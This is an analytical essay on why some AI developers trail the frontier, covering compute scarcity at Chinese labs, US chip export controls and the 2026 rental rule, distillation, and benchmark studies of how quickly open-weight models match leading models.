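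Meta fell far behind with Llama 4 despite having years of experience and one of the largest stocks of chips in the world, so an early start and ample compute together were not enough to keep it at the frontier. Second Thoughts attributes this to dysfunction and changes of leadership. Outsiders can't measure these factors, but they fit the facts better than either of the main explanations.

Scale is still a reasonable explanation for some of the lag. Neither company's AI lab had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and xAI had less than half as much, though both had plenty of chips compared with Chinese developers. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, a developer with half of OpenAI's compute would trail it by about three months. Both companies' lags were close to that in August 2026, but had been much longer before then. Scale may therefore limit how close a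 well-run follower can get to the leader, while organisation determines whether a company reaches that limit.

Most startups would not survive a failure as expensive as Llama 4, let alone spend tens of billions of dollars on another attempt. Meta could pay for its second attempt with advertising revenue, and xAI could draw on money from SpaceX and rent from its own data centres.

Meta may soon provide a better test. If its real start date is the founding of the new lab in mid-2025, it had been working for about 15 months when Muse Wonder came out. DeepSeek took 14 months to get near the frontier and xAI took 20, so Meta isn't unusually slow yet. By March 2027, Meta will also have had 20 months and, if the projections are right, will have about as much training compute as the leaders. If it is still several months behind then, neither inexperience nor a shortage of chips will convincingly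 explain the gap.

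## Developers with scarce compute: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax

Chinese AI startups have had far less compute than xAI or Meta, and some of them have been training models for much longer than others. Z.ai released its first language models more than two years before DeepSeek and Moonshot released theirs, but both have come closer to the frontier than Z.ai has. If a late start caused the lag, the most experienced of these companies should be the closest.

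### How scarce their compute is

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI says the gap with OpenAI was even wider. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That estimate may understate China's compute. The Institute for Progress puts China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips in 2026, while OpenAI began the year with 1.7 million, although the Chinese figure covers the whole country.

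Export controls are only one reason for the shortage. Even without them, Z.ai could not have afforded anything close to Anthropic's spending on compute. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and the company spent about twice that on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

The controls also had a large gap because, until November 2026, they restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but generally did not stop those companies from renting chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. According to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, compute rented overseas makes up an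 estimated 23% of China's total in 2026, and about two thirds of that rented compute is in Southeast Asia.

Some developers may have obtained restricted chips in other ways. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his own research showed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China.

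According to documents obtained by Bloomberg and described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, a small number for a company that trains models with trillions of parameters. These reports suggest that the startups have better chips than the controls are meant to allow, but they don't show how many.

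### Z.ai: an early start and a persistent lag

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019. It began releasing its GLM models in March 2021, nine months before Anthropic published its first large research model. The table compares Z.ai with two developers that started later.

| Developer | First language model | Closest measured approach to the frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
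| Z.ai | March 2021 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Moonshot | October 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | November 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 1 |

The Z.ai figure comes from CAISI and the other two from the ECI, so the difference between six months and four could be due to the different tests. But K3 also beat GLM-5.2 by six points on Artificial Analysis's index, which uses the same tests for both models, and the two were released only a month apart.

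A late start can't explain why Z.ai trails the frontier. The company had five years of practice when it released GLM-5.2, and Anthropic, which started later, was leading the field.

Z.ai faces a tighter restriction than most of its rivals. In January 2025, the US government put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that limits what American companies may sell to it. The listing can't have started the lag, because Z.ai hadn't reached the frontier before 2025 either. Its small budget is a more likely cause, though compute alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek got closer to the frontier.

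*China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, drew the opposite lesson from the same company. It argued that Z.ai's success under sanctions proved that restricting chips doesn't work, and said that the GLM-4.5 model needed only eight Nvidia H20 chips. But that is the number needed to run a copy of the finished model, and training it takes far more.

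Z.ai has been improving quickly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) fitted a separate trend line to each developer's ECI scores up to July 2026. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year, Moonshot 13.8 and OpenAI 14.3. Anthropic was gaining 18.1, or 25 if an estimated score for its Mythos Preview model is included. Each line is fitted to only a few models, so the differences between Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI could easily be noise.

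### DeepSeek: one month behind, then eight

R1 is the hardest case to explain by scale. DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch AI's guess for o1. At the growth rates used earlier, that should have put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind, but it was only one month behind.

The timing helps to explain this. OpenAI had only just shown that reasoning models worked, and Epoch AI notes that developers were rushing to work out a method that improved efficiency far more than most innovations do. For a short time, DeepSeek could get most of the benefit without the huge reinforcement-learning runs that came later.

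DeepSeek then fell back to about eight months behind with V4 Pro in April 2026. Its training compute had grown slowly. DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024, and pretraining V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24, roughly three times as much after 16 months. If the leaders' training compute grew fivefold a year, it rose about 8.5-fold over the same period, so DeepSeek's shortage became nearly three times as severe. That should have added three to five months to its lag, depending on how fast efficiency improves, but the lag grew by seven months.

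This calculation is rough because it assumes the fivefold rate and leaves reinforcement learning out of the V4 Pro total. Still, slow growth in compute could account for around half of DeepSeek's decline or more.

Chip restrictions also delayed DeepSeek more directly. In 2025, it tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, as Chinese officials had encouraged. The attempt failed and DeepSeek had to postpone the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

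DeepSeek is also a small company, with a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to an essay for ChinaTalk by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI. Qian adds that Chinese developers struggle to recruit researchers based in the United States, partly because people have less freedom to try out ideas where compute is short. The chip shortage may therefore be causing some of the apparent talent shortage.

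### Moonshot and the size of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Kimi K2, released a year earlier, had 1 trillion parameters and used 32 billion, Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*.

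The Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-September, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models.

Both ranks are a little misleading because the top scores in July were so close together. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists K3 as fourth, only 2.8 points below the leader and 1.4 above Claude Opus 4.8. A model in such a tight group can lose several places in two months without falling far behind. Moonshot said in its announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use.

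Much of the improvement probably came from K3's larger size. K3 has more active parameters than K2, so training it took 3.25 times as much compute per token. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 would have needed 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the same number of tokens, about as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would have needed 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

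If Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold efficiency gain is right and K3 was trained on at least as much text as K2, K3 had at least eight times K2's effective compute.

Moonshot's technical report presents Kimi K3's size as a deliberate choice. As genaiassembling summarizes the argument in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open-weight developers had quickly adopted reinforcement learning but had hardly scaled up pretraining, and most were stuck at around a trillion parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks K3 may be roughly what one would have expected from a Moonshot model of that size. He thinks distillation from Claude is part of the explanation, but nowhere near all of it, and doubts that Moonshot can soon scale up that much again.

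Moonshot and DeepSeek published their first large models a month apart, so their recent histories are useful to compare. Between November 2025 and July 2026, Moonshot's lag on the ECI fell from seven months to four, while DeepSeek's rose. This suggests that Moonshot scaled up faster, but we don't know how much text it used to train K3, and it may also have copied more.

A good model can attract more customers than its developer has the compute to serve. After K3 came out, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough chips.

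MiniMax has kept its models small. Its M3 model uses 23 billion parameters on each token, while three other open-weight models in the same comparison use 40 to 55 billion, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical paper on another open model. Training M3 on a given amount of text therefore took less than a quarter of the compute that K3 would have needed. This suits a company with MiniMax's budget, but MiniMax hasn't had a release comparable to R1 or K3, so its history is weaker evidence about the lag.

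### How Chinese researchers explain the lag

Several people who build these models discussed the question on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted in Beijing. ChinaTalk translated the discussion in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was the most pessimistic about the near future. He gave Chinese companies a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. He estimated that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large as China's.

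Lin was also worried about how his side's compute was used. In a Reuters report reposted on the forum SemiWiki, he says that serving customers probably takes up most of it, while OpenAI and others put huge amounts into next-generation research. A company in that position is further behind in research compute than in total compute. For example, if a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and uses half of them for research, while the follower uses only a fifth, the leader has 25 times as much compute for research.

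Lin did see one benefit in scarce compute, which had pushed Chinese researchers to design their models and hardware together so that large models could run on smaller, cheaper machines.

Tang Jie's warning that the gap may be widening came from the same summit. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. He named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle. Without them, Chinese factories can't make the most advanced chips in large numbers, no matter how much money a developer has.

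None of these speakers blamed a late start. Executives may prefer an explanation that doesn't fault their companies, and complaining about chips is also a way to ask the government for help. On the other hand, Z.ai had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange two days before the summit, an awkward time for Tang to tell investors that the gap might be growing.

### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

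Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, also argues, from the American side, that Chinese developers have world-class talent but a lack of compute holds them back. They have stayed close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. The paper adds that clever methods can't replace compute, because finding better ones takes experiments that also need compute.

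Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It competes with Chinese developers for customers, and its business would benefit from the paper's recommendations that the US government tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI.

The paper says that closing the loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which is more than its compute figure would normally imply. It cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China. With compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold a year in both countries, an 11-fold shortage gives a lag of less than 11 months, and a 24-month lag would require a 225-fold shortage.

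Anthropic's range becomes more plausible if China's compute grows more slowly than America's. If China's compute grows 1.9-fold a year, as the Institute for Progress expects, a developer with an 11-fold shortage would need 16 or 17 months to match today's frontier. The argument therefore depends more on whether controls can keep the compute gap growing than on its current size.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

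The US government closed much of the rental loophole on 19 November 2026. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use advanced American chips to provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

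At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to do the computation used to train R1. They would take just over a year for K3, even at the lowest estimate above. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough compute abroad to train a model like those of early 2025, but not a new flagship.

American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation a few weeks earlier. On 26 November, Reuters described the combined effect of these defences and the chip rule in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards had partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime,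 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

GLM-5.5 would have been a good test of the scale explanation, because Z.ai's start date hasn't changed and the new model would be about four times as large as the old one. If it comes out late and performs worse than expected, the restrictions will make the result hard to interpret.

Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027, but Reuters' source expects it around the middle of that year. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Another source says it has also begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI have become harder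 to get.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, but some independent evidence suggests that Chinese demand for rented chips has fallen. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, quotes the head of a company that tracks the rental market. He says Asian data centres that had been selling to Chinese companies now have chips to spare. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That is only a 7% fall, and prices had started to drop before the rule appeared.

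### Can Huawei's chips fill the gap?

A developer that loses rented Nvidia chips can try to train on Chinese ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on this. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether such systems can run reliably long enough to train a large model, according to Lin's article for VOA.

Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 35 to 50 × 10^15, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. A Chinese developer would need about 20 Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, along with software to make them work together. Huawei would have to make enormous numbers of these chips, but Anthropic's paper cites a projection that Huawei's output of compute will halve to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

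Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the performance gap to widen in the near term for this reason. In the longer run, he thinks the switch could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

### Will the lag reach nine months?

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, whereas Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models in September. The article gives no method for the nine-month figure. It attributes Z.ai's delay to a lack of chips, although Reuters' source blamed part of the delay so far on the defences against distillation.

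A nine-month lag is still quite plausible, even without restrictions. K3's lag on the ECI had already grown to six months by 1 September, and without a better Chinese model it would have reached nine on 1 December. But Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the autumn. It scores 47 on the current Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, though that gap can't be converted directly into months on the ECI.

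Longer gaps between releases would also raise the average lag. Suppose every new flagship is four months behind the frontier at release. If flagships come out every six months, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next release, and averages seven. If they come out once a year, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. Smaller updates would reduce both averages. But if Moonshot's fears are right, the average Chinese lag could grow by up to three months even if each new flagship is as close to the frontier at release as K3 was.

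### Two changes at once

By early December, the chip rule could have had only a limited effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the US government will decide case by case. The defences against distillation have been in place longer, so they are the more likely cause of delays in November. But suppliers and customers acted before the deadline. Moonshot, for example, reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

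From 2027, the two effects will overlap, and each could make the other worse. A developer that can't copy a rival's answers has to do more reinforcement learning of its own, just as it is losing the chips to do it. Distillation also requires a certain amount of compute, according to Anthropic's paper. If the lag then grew by six months, we couldn't simply divide those months between chips and copying.

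Comparing developers may help separate the effects of lost compute from those of lost access to Claude, because the two changes don't affect all developers equally. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek was collecting over three times as many exchanges with Claude per day in July as Moonshot was. Lost compute is the likelier reason if Moonshot falls back much further than DeepSeek in 2027, and lost access to Claude is the likelier reason if DeepSeek falls back further.

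Even this comparison has problems, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a company depends on them, and DeepSeek's figure covers only two weeks. DeepSeek could also have trouble with Huawei's chips again, as it did in 2025, and fall behind for a reason unrelated to distillation.

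## How quickly followers match each advance at the frontier

An average lag doesn't show how long a particular advance, such as the first reasoning model, stays exclusive to the company that made it. If that time were shrinking steadily, a late start or a shortage of compute would soon matter much less. The best-known evidence for such a trend comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude that open-weight models now match the first leading model of each new period in half the time they needed in the period before.

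### Three periods of progress

Cloutier and colleagues think one set of benchmarks should not be used for all models, because each benchmark suits only the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three periods and choose different tests for each. The early scaling tests cover school mathematics, short programming exercises, trivia and academic knowledge. The reasoning tests include competition mathematics and very difficult expert questions, and the agent tests cover software engineering, web research and banking tasks.

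| Period | Model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

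Meta released Llama 3.1-405B on 23 July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers on 1 March 2023.

### Is the time really halving?

The time followers took to match a frontier advance halved from 17 months to 8.5, then nearly halved again to 4.8. The last figure depends on starting the agent period with Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues chose mainly because experts found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the agent tests. With GPT-5.2 as the model to match, the second drop is less than a third.

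The choice of model matters even more in the early scaling period. By the study's scores, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. If we start from GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the times to match are about 7, 8.5 and 5 to 6 months, which show little trend.

The scoring method adds some uncertainty. The researchers express each score as a percentage of the period's best score on that test, then average across tests. A new model that does very well on one test therefore lowers the other models' scores on that test, which can change the order of two older models. The table gives an invented example.

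| Model | Test A | Test B | Average before the new model | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's | 20% | 80% | 90 | 70 |
| Follower's | 25% | 70% | 94 | 69 |
| New model | 50% | 80% | – | 100 |

The follower has matched the leader in one calculation but not in the other, although neither of their models has changed.

The ECI is a useful check because it puts models from all three periods on one scale. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, except for Kimi K3, which came out later.

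| Model to match | ECI | Open-weight model at or above that level | Time on the ECI | Time in the SemiAnalysis study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 114–118 | Yi-34B, November 2023, or Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | 8–14 months | About 17 months |
| o1-preview | 136.0 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |
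| GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At most 7.1 months | 6 months |

The first row has a range because Epoch AI scores two later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer one did worse. Even so, the ECI times fall between early scaling and reasoning, but not after that.

The frontier advanced faster in 2024, which could explain that single fall. At the faster pace, a follower that stayed the same number of points behind would have cut its lag by more than half.

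In the study, leading developers released a new model every 213 days on average in the early scaling period, every 120 days in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the agent period. Dividing the time followers took to match a leading model by these intervals gives 2.4 releases for early scaling, 2.2 for reasoning and 2.9 to 3.6 for agents. Followers now match leaders' models sooner, but by then the leaders have made at least as many new releases as before. Each release may now be a smaller advance, so this doesn't prove that followers are falling further behind.

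Cloutier and colleagues argue that delays for safety testing are not new, in response to the objection that leaders now test for longer, which would make followers look faster than they are. They put the delay before Claude Fable 5's release at 114 days at most, while OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model.

The delay between the end of training and release still matters a good deal for recent models. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the study's agent tests only five weeks after Fable 5 came out, but about five months after the assumed end of Fable 5's training. SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, so a model that matches it on these tests doesn't necessarily replace it.

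### Why other measures show a stable or growing lag

Other analyses of open-weight models differ on the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and included only open-weight models that outscored every earlier open-weight model. It compared each of these 23 models with the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 and was between 2.2 and 3.4 months for the latest models in June 2026.

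The early part of this decline is uncertain because the index consists of hard, recent tests on which older models all score poorly. The latest lags are also much shorter than some other estimates. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by 2.2 months on this measure but by eight months in CAISI's evaluation.

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a company blog post from June, shows how much the estimated lag of open-weight models depends on the measure. A trend line through one index implied that these models would catch up on the date in the title, but the average lag across separate datasets stayed at just under five months throughout. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most other lags grew moderately.

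The date has passed, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is still 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's averages have hardly changed, and the study of 17 benchmarks found that the lag has grown since January 2025.

These results are easier to reconcile if the lag moves in cycles, as Cloutier and colleagues argue. A leader develops a new method and jumps ahead. Other developers work out how to reproduce it and close the gap, and the next advance opens a new one. The lag is therefore smallest just after followers successfully copy an advance. Followers look almost level in a chart that ends with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but they seem to be falling behind in a chart that begins there.

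Followers can copy each advance faster without spending less time behind. If leaders introduce a new method every 12 months and followers take eight months to copy it, followers trail for two thirds of the time. If copying takes only five months but a new method arrives every five months, they trail all the time.

Lists of matched advances are also biased because they leave out advances that nobody has matched yet. In July, for example, Kimi K3 still scored far below Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, on the hacking test ExploitBench. Including such cases would raise the average time to match an advance.

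How long followers take to catch up also depends on the skill. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The lag may be shorter for coding, because followers have good reasons to concentrate on a skill that customers value and whose results a computer can check.

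### Earlier replications

AlphaFold 2 is an example from another field of an advance that outsiders rebuilt within months. According to GeekWire, Minkyung Baek and colleagues at the University of Washington began work on a similar approach, RoseTTAFold, although DeepMind hadn't released the details, and posted a paper on it in June 2021. The journal *Science* published the paper on 15 July, a little over seven months after DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2.

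UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* says RoseTTAFold "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. RoseTTAFold scored about ten points lower on accuracy, so the seven-month lag would be longer if a match required an equal score. The definition of a match also affects lags for language models, where, for example, Epoch AI's rule of counting near-matches shortens a six-month lag to four months.

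Early estimates for language models also varied widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

### Why a 3% gap says little about months

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

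The gap between a leader's and a follower's percentage scores tends to shrink as a test becomes too easy, even if the follower isn't catching up. In the equation from the 809-model study, for example, having a tenth of the leader's compute always lowers a follower's score by the same amount in log-odds, but the percentage gap almost disappears as the leader approaches 100%.

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Percentage gap |
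|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 80% | 65% | 19% |
| 95% | 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% |

This effect alone probably can't explain the fall on LiveBench. A gap in ability that produces a 3% difference at scores like these would never produce quite a 15% difference on an easier or harder test, so the Chinese models seem to have made real gains. How much they gained depends on the highest score a model can realistically reach. If faulty questions made it impossible to score above 85, for example, DeepSeek's remaining gap in log-odds would be almost six times as large as the raw scores imply.

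Converting even an accurate percentage gap into a time lag requires the history of the best scores on the same test. The same 3% gap would mean DeepSeek was a month behind if the best American score had passed 81.1 a month before DeepSeek reached it, or a year behind if the best score had passed that level a year earlier and then barely improved. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, also warned that such rankings shift. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

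*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) has a clearer example of a ceiling. It tests whether models can use information about cyber threats to write rules that detect attacks. On one stage, two open-weight models and two OpenAI models scored perfectly. The best open-weight and closed models differed by at most 0.04 on every measure, and the paper warns against treating such small differences as a ranking. The median open-weight model led on two stages under the original scoring rules, but the median closed model led on both after the researchers changed the scoring.

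These results are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in cyber capabilities, because a test that the best models on both sides have nearly mastered can't measure how far apart they are on harder work.

### Do developers improve most where they trail?

If followers copy the leaders, they should improve fastest in the skills where they are furthest behind. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for this pattern in ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

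They studied 106 occasions between 2024 and 2026 when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each occasion, they compared the old and new models in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, which gave 848 observations. They then fitted this equation:

improvement = developer's norm for the category + category's trend that quarter + β × gap + ε

The gap is the number of points by which the old model trailed the best rival in that category. The estimated β is 0.48, so if a developer trails by 60 points in mathematics and 20 in creative writing, its next model should gain about 19 points more in mathematics than in creative writing, other things being equal.

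Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Suppose voters happen to underrate a model's mathematics by ten points. The error makes both the measured gap and the next model's measured improvement ten points too large. A positive β could then appear even if nobody was catching up.

Raman and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Correcting for the known uncertainty in the ratings lowered β only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models separately on each half. Any apparent improvement from one half to the other had to be noise, and it produced a false β of only about 0.10. These votes covered just four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories, but voting errors are unlikely to explain most of the result.

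However, both checks concern errors in the ratings, and a model can also actually be unusually weak. A developer might choose poor mathematics data for one model and ordinary data for the next. The second model would then be better at mathematics even if the developer had copied nothing from a rival.

The study also estimated the effects of the old model's rating and the best rival's rating separately. About a third of the old model's unusual strength or weakness carried over to the next model (a coefficient of 0.36), while a stronger rival had no detectable effect (−0.08, with a standard error of 0.12). If developers were pulled towards the leader, a stronger rival should have predicted a better new model. The 0.48 therefore looks more like a measure of how fast developers return to their own normal level than of how fast followers catch up.

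The study has more direct evidence that developers are getting closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. But votes are a limited measure of ability, because people may split them evenly when two models both answer an everyday question well, even if one model is much better at difficult work.

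### Different followers close each gap

A developer that matches one advance may not match the next, even with Meta's experience and chips. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B completed the early scaling period in the SemiAnalysis study, but Meta did not repeat this with reasoning. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.1 on the ECI, below o1-preview, which was then seven months old. DeepSeek was the first to match o1-preview but then fell back, while Moonshot and Z.ai matched the first leading agent models.

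The time to match an advance is how long the first follower takes to do so, and most developers take longer. It can also fall simply because more companies are trying. If each follower takes anywhere from six to 12 months at random, the first of two will take eight months on average, and the first of five will take seven. More Chinese developers now release strong open-weight models than in 2023, so the larger number of followers may explain part of the improvement since then.

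Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, will be a useful test of how quickly followers catch up. If they take four to seven months, as they have on the ECI since 2024, an open-weight model should match it between March and June 2027. A longer delay would fit the expected effects of the autumn restrictions on chips and distillation, but an unusually large advance by Anthropic could also cause one.
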